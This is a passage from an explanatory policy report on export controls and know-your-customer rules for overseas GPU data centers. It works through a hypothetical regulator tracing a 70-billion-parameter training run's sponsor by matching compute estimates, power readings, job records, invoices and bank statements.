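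The Bureau of Industry and Security recognized this problem in its guidance on the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 rule that it never enforced and has now rescinded. The guidance acknowledged that different companies may own a data center, guard it, own its computers, secure their software and use them. The bureau wanted the owner of the computers to apply for the special authorization then available to data centers. The owner of the computers would be the natural applicant under the new rule too, but the November rule's introduction refers to the owner or operator of the "data center".

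Landlords can also be liable because US export rules prohibit storing, servicing or financing an item with knowledge that someone has violated the rules in connection with it. A colocation operator that learns its tenant's servers are there illegally may break the law by continuing to house them. This gives a landlord a strong reason to act on what it knows, and possibly a reason to avoid learning more.

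### What lawyers dispute

Much of the disagreement is about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers were legal. Morrison Foerster call the bureau's claims about their legal status "significant but contestable". If those deployments were already illegal, neoclouds that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could face penalties for years of earlier business. Wiley read the new rule as narrowing but not entirely overturning the old position.

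The bureau's authority is also in question. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a bill, passed by the House of Representatives, that would let the bureau regulate remote access directly. Supporters wanted to close what many saw as a gap in the bureau's powers. A company challenging the November rule could argue that Congress wouldn't need the bill if the bureau already had those powers. The government could answer that the rule controls exports and transfers of chips, which are already within the bureau's authority.

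The government issued the rule without first asking for public comments, citing a 2018 export-control law, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies question the TPP limit and how it combines linked sites in their comments.

### Customer checks in other US rules

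A separate rule from January 2026 covers chips that the US allows companies to sell to China itself. The bureau normally refused licenses for these chips before, but now considers applications case by case. One condition is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). According to Morgan Lewis, the checks must cover the recipient's customers and end users, particularly anyone on a US blacklist or with links to a foreign military. Pillsbury lists physical security as another requirement.

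The January checks have a different purpose from the November ones. A Chinese cloud company that lawfully receives these chips may serve Chinese customers, as long as it keeps out prohibited ones. The US also relies on that company to do the checks, in a country where American inspectors would have trouble verifying the results.

Neither rule requires clouds inside the United States to identify all their foreign customers. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American providers of cloud infrastructure, including dedicated servers, to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details and network addresses, and to verify who owned it. Providers would also have had to make their foreign resellers run similar checks, and to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models.

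The proposal was still not binding in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the training reports. The identity checks rested on a separate order from 2021, but they appear to have stalled too. The November 2026 rule concerns overseas data centers, so it doesn't replace either requirement in the United States. A Chinese company that rents GPUs in Texas may therefore get less scrutiny under these rules than one that rents them in Malaysia.

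### Norway, the European Union and Singapore

Since July 1, 2026, data center companies in Norway have had to be able to supply information about their customers, whatever country those customers are from. How useful this is depends on whom the law counts as a customer. A landlord that rents a building to Nscale could truthfully supply only Nscale's name, even if ByteDance rents the GPUs inside.

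The European Union's cybersecurity law, NIS2, also requires cloud and data center companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. EU energy rules require data centers with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their energy use. Under the AI Act, companies that develop models may have to document how they trained them, but a neocloud doesn't have to identify everyone using its GPUs. These rules could produce records of a site's electricity use and of a model's developer without connecting the two.

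Singapore's 2024 changes to its Cybersecurity Act also focus on keeping major cloud and data center services secure. But prosecutors can use its criminal law against lies about customers, and in 2025 they charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the equipment. A written statement about the end user makes such a case easier to bring, even if no law requires the supplier to ask for one.

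### Conditions set by chip sellers

Some sellers of NVIDIA chips set stricter conditions than the law requires. They have told neoclouds they won't supply GPUs if any of the computing power will go to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). NVIDIA had earlier said it wouldn't sell to customers that rented more than half their GPUs to Chinese companies.

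A neocloud with 10,000 H100s at one site could rent up to 5,000 of them to Chinese companies under NVIDIA's earlier limit. The November rule allows up to 757 without a license, or more with one, and the stricter sellers allow none.

A complete ban is simpler to write into a contract than a limit, but no easier to verify. The seller has to rely on the neocloud's promise, and the neocloud may have to rely on a reseller's. A careful seller could ask for customer lists or the right to audit them, which might let it see more of the resale chain than the landlord can. The ban also gives neoclouds a reason to conceal Chinese customers by selling to them through resellers, though a neocloud caught doing this could lose its supply of chips.

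The conditions are already affecting the market. Stan reports that owners have put thousands of B300 GPUs up for sale since the rule took effect, many of which had been meant for data centers serving Chinese companies. Rental prices for the B300 have fallen about 7% in a month. Those sales will create new owners and contracts, so anyone tracing a machine later will have to work out who had it on the date in question.

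### Keeping records and handing them over

US export rules generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years and produce them when officials ask. The records include contracts, invoices and letters, and would normally include the checks a neocloud made before renting out restricted chips. They don't clearly include every power reading, network log or job name, so an investigator five years later might find a complete file on the customer but no record of what it ran.

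The November rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts shipments to companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent if the seller meets reporting requirements. The seller must report monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These reports could show which company received the chips, but not necessarily who rents them.

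An American investigator's access to a neocloud's records depends on what the records contain. The Stored Communications Act covers companies that offer storage or computing to the public. The government can get a customer's name, address, session times, network addresses and means of payment with a subpoena. It needs a court order based on specific facts for most other records about the customer, and generally needs a warrant for content.

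A single Slurm record could fall into more than one of these categories. The account name identifies the customer, the running time describes the use of the service, and a stored job script is arguably content. An investigator who wants the whole record may therefore need a warrant. A colocation operator that supplies only space and power is probably outside the act, so the government could get its leases and badge logs with an ordinary subpoena.

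The government can also require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while it seeks an order. This could save audit logs that a lessor would otherwise delete after 30 days, but only if the request arrives before then. Since August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to order a provider in another to produce electronic evidence for criminal cases, usually within ten days. All of these powers depend on the provider having made the record.

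### Would compelled monitoring violate privacy?

Governments could require operators to monitor their customers' workloads and not just keep invoices, but companies have good reasons to object. A drug company's code and data may be worth more than the servers they run on, and an operator that must inspect them could leak them. A competitor could also infer from the size of a training run alone that the company is about to launch a product.

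The constitutional objection to compelled monitoring in the United States is that it could amount to a search without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment normally restricts the government rather than private companies, but the Supreme Court held in 1989 that it can also apply when regulations encourage a private company to conduct a search. It would apply more clearly to a neocloud that opened every customer's files on the government's orders than it did in that case.

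The usual reply is that the government can learn enough from metadata, and the proposal by Heim and colleagues relies on this view. Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s support this approach. The Court held that people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for records they share with a bank or for the telephone numbers they dial, and it upheld a law requiring banks to keep records of their customers.

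In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that the government generally needs a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's past cell phone locations, because such detailed records reveal so much about their life. A company's GPU power readings are less personal, but login times and network addresses could show where a researcher was working each day. In the EU, these login and address records are usually personal data, so operators need a legal basis to collect them and must limit how long they keep them.

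Perhaps the closest comparison is a 2015 case about a Los Angeles law that required hotels to record guests' names and show the register to police on demand. The court struck down the inspection requirement because hotels could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied, but it left in place the duty to keep a register. A law that required neoclouds to identify their customers but let the companies challenge demands for the records would be more likely to survive in court than one that gave officials constant access.

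The constitutional objection is weaker against the November rule than against the 2024 proposal. Foreign companies operating abroad generally can't rely on the Fourth Amendment, and the rule mainly requires ownership information and chip counts, which are ordinary business records. The recommender exemption is harder to verify from such records, because an operator that wanted proof of what the GPUs were doing might have to examine content or ask the customer to prove it through confidential computing.

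### Does the law reward operators for looking?

A rule that depends on what a neocloud knows can discourage it from checking a reseller's customers. If it checks and finds a large Chinese company, it has to apply for a license or give up the contract. It can keep the revenue by not checking, though it risks someone proving that it should have known.

US export rules partly address this by treating deliberate avoidance as evidence of knowledge. Older guidance also told exporters not to "self-blind", but it let them accept a customer's statements when there were no warning signs and no specific duty to investigate. The November rule creates such a duty by requiring due diligence. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025) reports that an official had already said that year that the bureau planned larger penalties for companies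 that ignored warning signs or checked too little.

Enforcement also has to be likely enough to deter violations. The maximum civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction. If a contract has profit margin m and the chance of being caught is d, a neocloud that considers only money gains from not checking when m > 2d. With a 20% margin, it would gain unless the chance of being caught were at least 10%. The calculation leaves out prison sentences and blacklisting, either of which could harm the company's managers far more than the fine.

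Greenberg Traurig note that most export controls impose strict liability, so they apply whether or not a company knew it was breaking them, although knowledge can increase the penalty. A neocloud that sends chips to Malaysia without the license now required for that country can't defend itself by saying it didn't know who would use them. It could use that defense under the remote-access provision, because the need for a license there depends on what the neocloud knew.

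Operators therefore have good reason to check ownership, which the rule specifically requires, and less reason to examine anything else. For example, a neocloud's flow logs might show that most of a reseller's logins come from a Chinese company's network. Reading those logs may give the neocloud knowledge that obliges it to act. If it instead deletes them unread after 30 days, a prosecutor would have to show that it was avoiding the facts, possibly without the logs as evidence.

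## How could the records be joined to identify a run's sponsor?

Investigators can join two companies' records when both contain the same specific detail, such as a server's serial number, the minute a job stopped or the number of GPU-hours on an invoice. The hypothetical case below shows how much this can reveal about a run's sponsor.

An anonymous account publishes the weights of a language model with 70 billion parameters and says the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A regulator with the power to demand records wants to know who sponsored the training run. The sponsor is a software company that wanted to hide its plans from competitors. It worked through a shell company, which hired a few engineers and rented 4,096 H100s from a reseller. The reseller rented them from a neocloud, whose servers are in a colocation operator's building.

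### How large was the run?

The regulator can estimate the total computation from the model's size and the amount of training data:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the factor of 6 as the number of operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and four more operations in the backward pass.

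The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. The omission is usually small. *Apertus* (2025) reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations for a real Swiss model with the same number of parameters and tokens, 7% more than the formula gives. The error is much larger if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts only the active ones. If the published model used 10 billion of its 70 billion parameters for each token, the run would have needed about a seventh of the computation.

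The next step is to convert operations into GPU-hours. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives an H100's top speed as 989 teraflops (trillion operations a second) for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 teraflops, but that speed depends on a shortcut for skipping zeros that large training runs seldom use. A regulator who used NVIDIA's figure by mistake would underestimate the GPU-hours by half.

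No run sustains its chips' top speed. The share of that speed that goes into useful work is called utilization, and 40% is a reasonable starting estimate. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43% for Meta's largest Llama 3 model on 8,192 to 16,384 H100s.

GPU-hours = 6.3 × 10²⁴ / (0.40 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600) ≈ 4.42 million

The run would take 45 days on 4,096 GPUs. At 1.4 kW per GPU, it would draw about 5.7 MW and use 6.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh). At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $8.8 million.

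The table shows how the results change with utilization.

| Utilization | Where the figure comes from | GPU-hours | Days on 4,096 GPUs | Energy | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | *Deep Ignorance*, on 128 H100s | 3.2 million | 32 | 4.4 GWh | $6.3 million |
| 40% | Assumption used here | 4.4 million | 45 | 6.2 GWh | $8.8 million |
| 28% | Meta's GPU-hours for Llama 3 70B | 6.4 million | 65 | 9.0 GWh | $12.8 million |
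| 18% | *Beam Model Technical Report*, on newer B300s | 9.8 million | 100 | 13.8 GWh | $19.7 million |

The third row may be the best guide, because Meta reports using 6.4 million H100-hours to train a model of the same size on slightly more than 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* reports a similar total of about 6 million GPU-hours, over about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. Running without a break, those GPUs could have supplied 6 million GPU-hours in 61 days, so a run's dates can also cover a good deal of time when some or all of the GPUs weren't training.

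The power figure is less uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies a GPU's rated power by 1.82 for the equipment around it and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses in the building, which gives about 1.45 kW for a 700-watt H100. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) reports a peak of 8.4 kW for an eight-GPU server. That would mean 1.05 kW per GPU before cooling, or 4.6 GWh for the whole run. Epoch AI separately estimates, based on newer servers at peak load, that a site's total power is 2.44 times that of its GPUs. This would mean 1.7 kW per H100, or 7.6 GWh for the run.

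The $2 price is low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also gives a median advertised price of $3.53 in mid-October. The run would cost $12.1 million at the transaction price or $15.6 million at the advertised price.

Across all these assumptions, the cost ranges from $6.3 million to about $35 million. That range is too wide to pick out a particular invoice, but the regulator knows to look for a customer with thousands of GPUs for at least a month. To narrow the search further, it needs the figures the companies recorded at the time.

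### Who would hold each number?

Suppose the neocloud bills the reseller every 15 days and the reseller charges the shell company $2.20 per GPU-hour. The software company sends the shell company $3.3 million before each of the three bills is due.

| Figure | Amount in this case | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | 70 billion and 15 trillion | The shell company's engineers |
| Operations | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Perhaps nobody, though the engineers and the neocloud could each estimate it |
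| GPU-hours and dates | 4.42 million over 45 days | Neocloud |
| Electricity | 6.2 GWh | Colocation operator |
| Reseller's payments to the neocloud | $8.8 million | Both companies and their banks |
| Shell company's payments to the reseller | $9.7 million | Both companies and their banks |
| Software company's payments to the shell company | $9.9 million | Both companies and their banks |

The neocloud and the colocation operator have most of the evidence about the run, but neither has a record of the software company.

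### Matching by size, time, place and payment

The regulator first asks neoclouds which customers had enough capacity for the run. Heim and colleagues expect billing data to show this. Several neoclouds reply, and one names the reseller.

Reserved capacity gives only an upper limit on what a customer ran. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports about 2 million GPU-hours in its logged training runs, while the project received 9 million. Some of the rest went to later training stages, tests and experiments. A regulator that treated a project's whole allocation as one run could overestimate the run's size several times over.

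The neocloud's storage records help connect one job to the published model. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 0.98 terabytes. If the job regularly wrote files of that size, it could have produced the model, but so could any other job training a model of the same size.

Interruptions are much more distinctive. Meta's Llama 3 training had 466 in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, according to the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). At the same rate per GPU, 4,096 GPUs would have about 97 in 45 days. Each normally stops the whole job, so its time should appear in the neocloud's job records, the engineers' training log and, if the stop lasts long enough, the building's power readings.

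A list of 97 times is very unlikely to match another list by accident. There are 12,960 five-minute intervals in 45 days, so if an unrelated hall also had 97 power dips at random times, we would expect about 97 × 97 / 12,960, or 0.7, matches. Even if clocks that disagree by five minutes tripled that number, 60 matches would be very strong evidence that the two lists describe the same job. The regulator would have to exclude events that affect many jobs at once, such as grid faults and planned maintenance.

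The neocloud already knows which building its servers are in, so comparing its job records with the power readings mainly checks that the records are genuine. The engineers' training log is more useful. If the regulator finds the log for the published model on an engineer's laptop, the restart times can tie the model to a particular job on particular servers, whatever the job was called.

To match records by place, the regulator looks up the job's servers in the neocloud's inventory, which gives their serial numbers and racks. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, scattering a 512-GPU job around a cluster can slow it two- or threefold, so the job probably filled neighboring racks. The colocation operator can then say which power panels fed those racks and whether they carried about 5.7 MW on the dates the job ran. Delivery records and repair tickets with the same serial numbers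 can show that the servers were there.

Payments are easier to match by the quantity billed than by the dollar amount. For each 15-day period, the neocloud bills the reseller $2,949,120 and the reseller bills the shell company $3,244,032. The amounts differ, but both invoices are for 1,474,560 GPU-hours. The consultancy's bill in the earlier drug company example listed no quantity that could be matched this way.

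### The step from the shell company to the sponsor

The technical records lead no further than the shell company and its engineers. The link to the sponsor comes from the shell company's bank statements, which show $3.3 million arriving from the software company two days before each payment to the reseller, and almost no other income. If the money had come from a second shell company, the regulator would have to get that company's bank records too, possibly from another country.

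The statements show who paid, but a sponsor also directs the work. To show that the software company did so, the regulator needs a contract, messages or testimony showing that the company chose the model's purpose, approved the budget or was to receive the weights. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI development. An engineer who attended weekly calls with the software company could supply evidence that isn't in the server logs.

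Ownership records can help the regulator decide whose bank statements to request. They may name the software company, or only a director who lends their name for a fee. The owner may also be missing from the register. In March 2025, for example, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the federal register. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing banks' "enhanced due diligence" for customers who want very large amounts of computing. This can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns or controls the customer. If the reseller had ordered such a report before the run, the regulator might find the software company's name in the reseller's files.

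The table compares the main records. The retention periods are typical ones, and the law or a contract can require longer.

| Record | Holder | What it shows | Usual retention | Ease of falsification | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease or license | Colocation operator | Tenant, site and power capacity | Years | Hard to change later, since both sides have copies | Tenant |
| Power readings | Colocation operator | Size and dates of the load | Varies; billing totals last for years | Hard for a tenant, except by changing the work | Workload |
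| Door log | Colocation operator | Whose badge opened which door | Probably at least one audit cycle | Easy if people share badges | Tenant |
| GPU readings | Lessor or neocloud | Activity of each GPU | Weeks in full, longer in an archive | Hard out-of-band, easier if the tenant controls the software | Workload |
| Job records | Neocloud | User name, servers and times | Often until someone deletes them | Names are easy to fake, times and servers are hard | Workload and tenant |
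| Portal audit log | Lessor or neocloud | Who managed the servers, and from what address | Sometimes only 30 days | Easy to use an intermediary's address | Tenant |
| Orders and invoices | Buyer and seller | Buyer, quantity and price | Years | The buyer can be a front, but the quantity is hard to change | Tenant |
| Customer checks | Neocloud or reseller | Claimed identity, owners and purpose | Often five years | Easy if the seller only collects documents | Tenant, sometimes sponsor |
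| Bank records | Banks on both sides | Payer, payee, amount and date | Usually at least five years | The payment is hard to fake, its stated purpose is easy | Sponsor |
| Ownership filings | Company registers | Directors and declared owners | Usually many years | Easy with a stand-in director or owner | Sponsor |
| Project contract and messages | Shell company and sponsor | Who set the goals and receives the model | No fixed period | Fairly easy, unless both sides or a third party have copies | Sponsor |

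### How investigators do this in other fields

Sanctions investigators have a similar problem with ships, whose owners often hide behind shell companies. In 2019, US prosecutors moved to seize the Wise Honest, a North Korean coal carrier. The ship had stopped broadcasting its position in 2017, but images showed it loading coal in North Korea in March 2018. Prosecutors combined the images with shipping documents and records of more than $750,000 in payments connected to that cargo, which had passed through a US bank. The images showed what the ship was doing and the payments helped show who was doing business with it, as power readings and bank statements would for a training run.

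Cybercrime investigators often begin with good technical records that contain no names. In 2016, a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex. Bitcoin transfers are public, but they identify the parties only by strings of characters. Investigators followed the coins to accounts at other exchanges, and the customer records there helped lead them to Ilya Lichtenstein and Heather Morgan, a couple in New York. They found the private keys to most of the stolen coins in a file in Lichtenstein's cloud storage. He later admitted to the hack.

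The keys were such strong evidence because hardly anyone else could have had them. For a training run, the closest equivalent is a set of unpublished checkpoints. Finding the checkpoints from days 10, 20 and 30 at the software company would suggest that it had access to the run itself, or at least knew someone who did. A copy of the published model would be weak evidence, because anyone can download it.

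These cases also took years and relied on courts, banks and exchanges that were used to such requests. A neocloud may never have been asked to match its job records with someone else's power readings, and its staff may need to explain what each field means.

### Innocent explanations

A lender's payments could look the same as the software company's. Lenders often release money in stages as bills fall due, so $3.3 million might arrive two days before each payment under an ordinary loan. The loan agreement would help tell the two apart, because a lender expects repayment with interest and usually doesn't choose the training data. Megaspeed's deposits from Apex could likewise be either loans or sponsorship.

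The money could also come from an investor, a foundation giving a grant, or a customer paying in advance for a model that the shell company had designed on its own. If the software company owned the shell company, it might fund dozens of subsidiaries without its managers knowing about each project. Three companies could also share the cost of a model, in which case the regulator would be wrong to stop after finding the first sponsor.

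Using a shell company isn't evidence of wrongdoing. Companies often set one up to keep a product secret, to share ownership with a partner or to limit their losses if a project fails.

A former employee could have leaked the model, or a hacker could have stolen and published it, without the sponsor's involvement. The search would still lead to the company that sponsored the training, but that company might be the victim of the leak or theft.

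Small doubts about each link can add up. Suppose the regulator is 90% sure of each of five things: that this job produced the model, that the reseller's account controlled the servers, that the shell company was the reseller's customer, that the money came from the software company, and that the software company directed the work. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. A genuine contract describing the model, made between the shell company and the software company, could make several of these links unnecessary.

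### Shared clusters and missing logs

The case would be harder if the reseller had divided the 4,096 GPUs between two customers. The neocloud's invoices would be the same, and the building's total power might look much the same. Separate job records would show the split. If the customers ran their own scheduler, the neocloud's switches might still show two groups of servers that exchanged little data with each other. A hardware fault would stop only half of the GPUs. Any of these signs would give the regulator reason to ask the reseller which customer had which servers.

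A classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's could confirm that both jobs were training, but not which of them produced the model.

Some records could disappear before anyone knows there is something to investigate. If the neocloud keeps its portal audit logs for 30 days, the logs from the first 15 days of a 45-day run are already gone when the run ends. If the model comes out four months later, all of the run's audit logs may be gone. The regulator would probably still find the contracts, invoices and bank statements, and perhaps the job records.

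If the colocation operator had kept only monthly electricity totals, the regulator could no longer match the 97 interruptions. The run would use about 4.1 GWh in a full month, which could be a large share of the building's total. But if the same servers had been busy with other work before and after the run, the monthly totals might hardly change.

Missing logs are weak evidence of concealment, because most operators delete data on a schedule to save money and protect privacy. The gap would be more suspicious if someone had deleted this customer's job records early and kept other customers' records. Backups or a log of administrators' actions could show whether that happened.

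### Planted evidence

Someone who wanted to blame a competitor could name it in a job's title or on an order form. Heim and colleagues note that customers can falsify much of the information they give about themselves, such as names and addresses. They consider it very difficult or impossible for customers to alter the technical details used for billing, such as the number of hours used. A customer can therefore fake its identity much more easily than the size of its run.

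Investigators should also check where the information in each record came from. If the shell company told the reseller that it worked for a certain bank, the bank's name might appear in the reseller's customer file, on its invoices and in a support ticket at the neocloud. All three records would repeat one statement by the shell company, so their agreement would not be independent confirmation. A payment from the bank's own account would be much better evidence, because the bank would have made that record itself.

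Even a real payment can point to the wrong sponsor if a criminal has taken over the account or an employee has sent the money without permission. The regulator should therefore give the supposed sponsor a chance to respond before naming it. If the software company is innocent, it might be able to show that it reported the payments as fraud months before the model appeared.

### Runs divided among providers

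A developer may use several providers for ordinary reasons, such as no single provider having enough GPUs. Each provider then sees only part of the run and might not consider the customer large. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the main limitation of providers' billing records and metadata, since nobody combines them across companies.

Investigators could look for providers whose customers exchanged data during the same period. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests comparing the volume of data and the network addresses involved, but describes this as likely to be difficult unless providers share information. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) compares the problem to bank customers splitting transactions to stay below a reporting threshold, and proposes that providers share information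 to find a buyer who is spreading purchases among them. This would require providers to reveal customer details to their competitors, so they might prefer to report to a government office that makes the comparison for them.

The payments may be easier to connect than the computing. If four shell companies each rented GPUs from a different neocloud, no neocloud would know about the other three rentals. But if the software company funded all four shell companies from one account, that account's statement would list them all. A regulator that traced one shell company's money back to the account could use the statement to find the other three.
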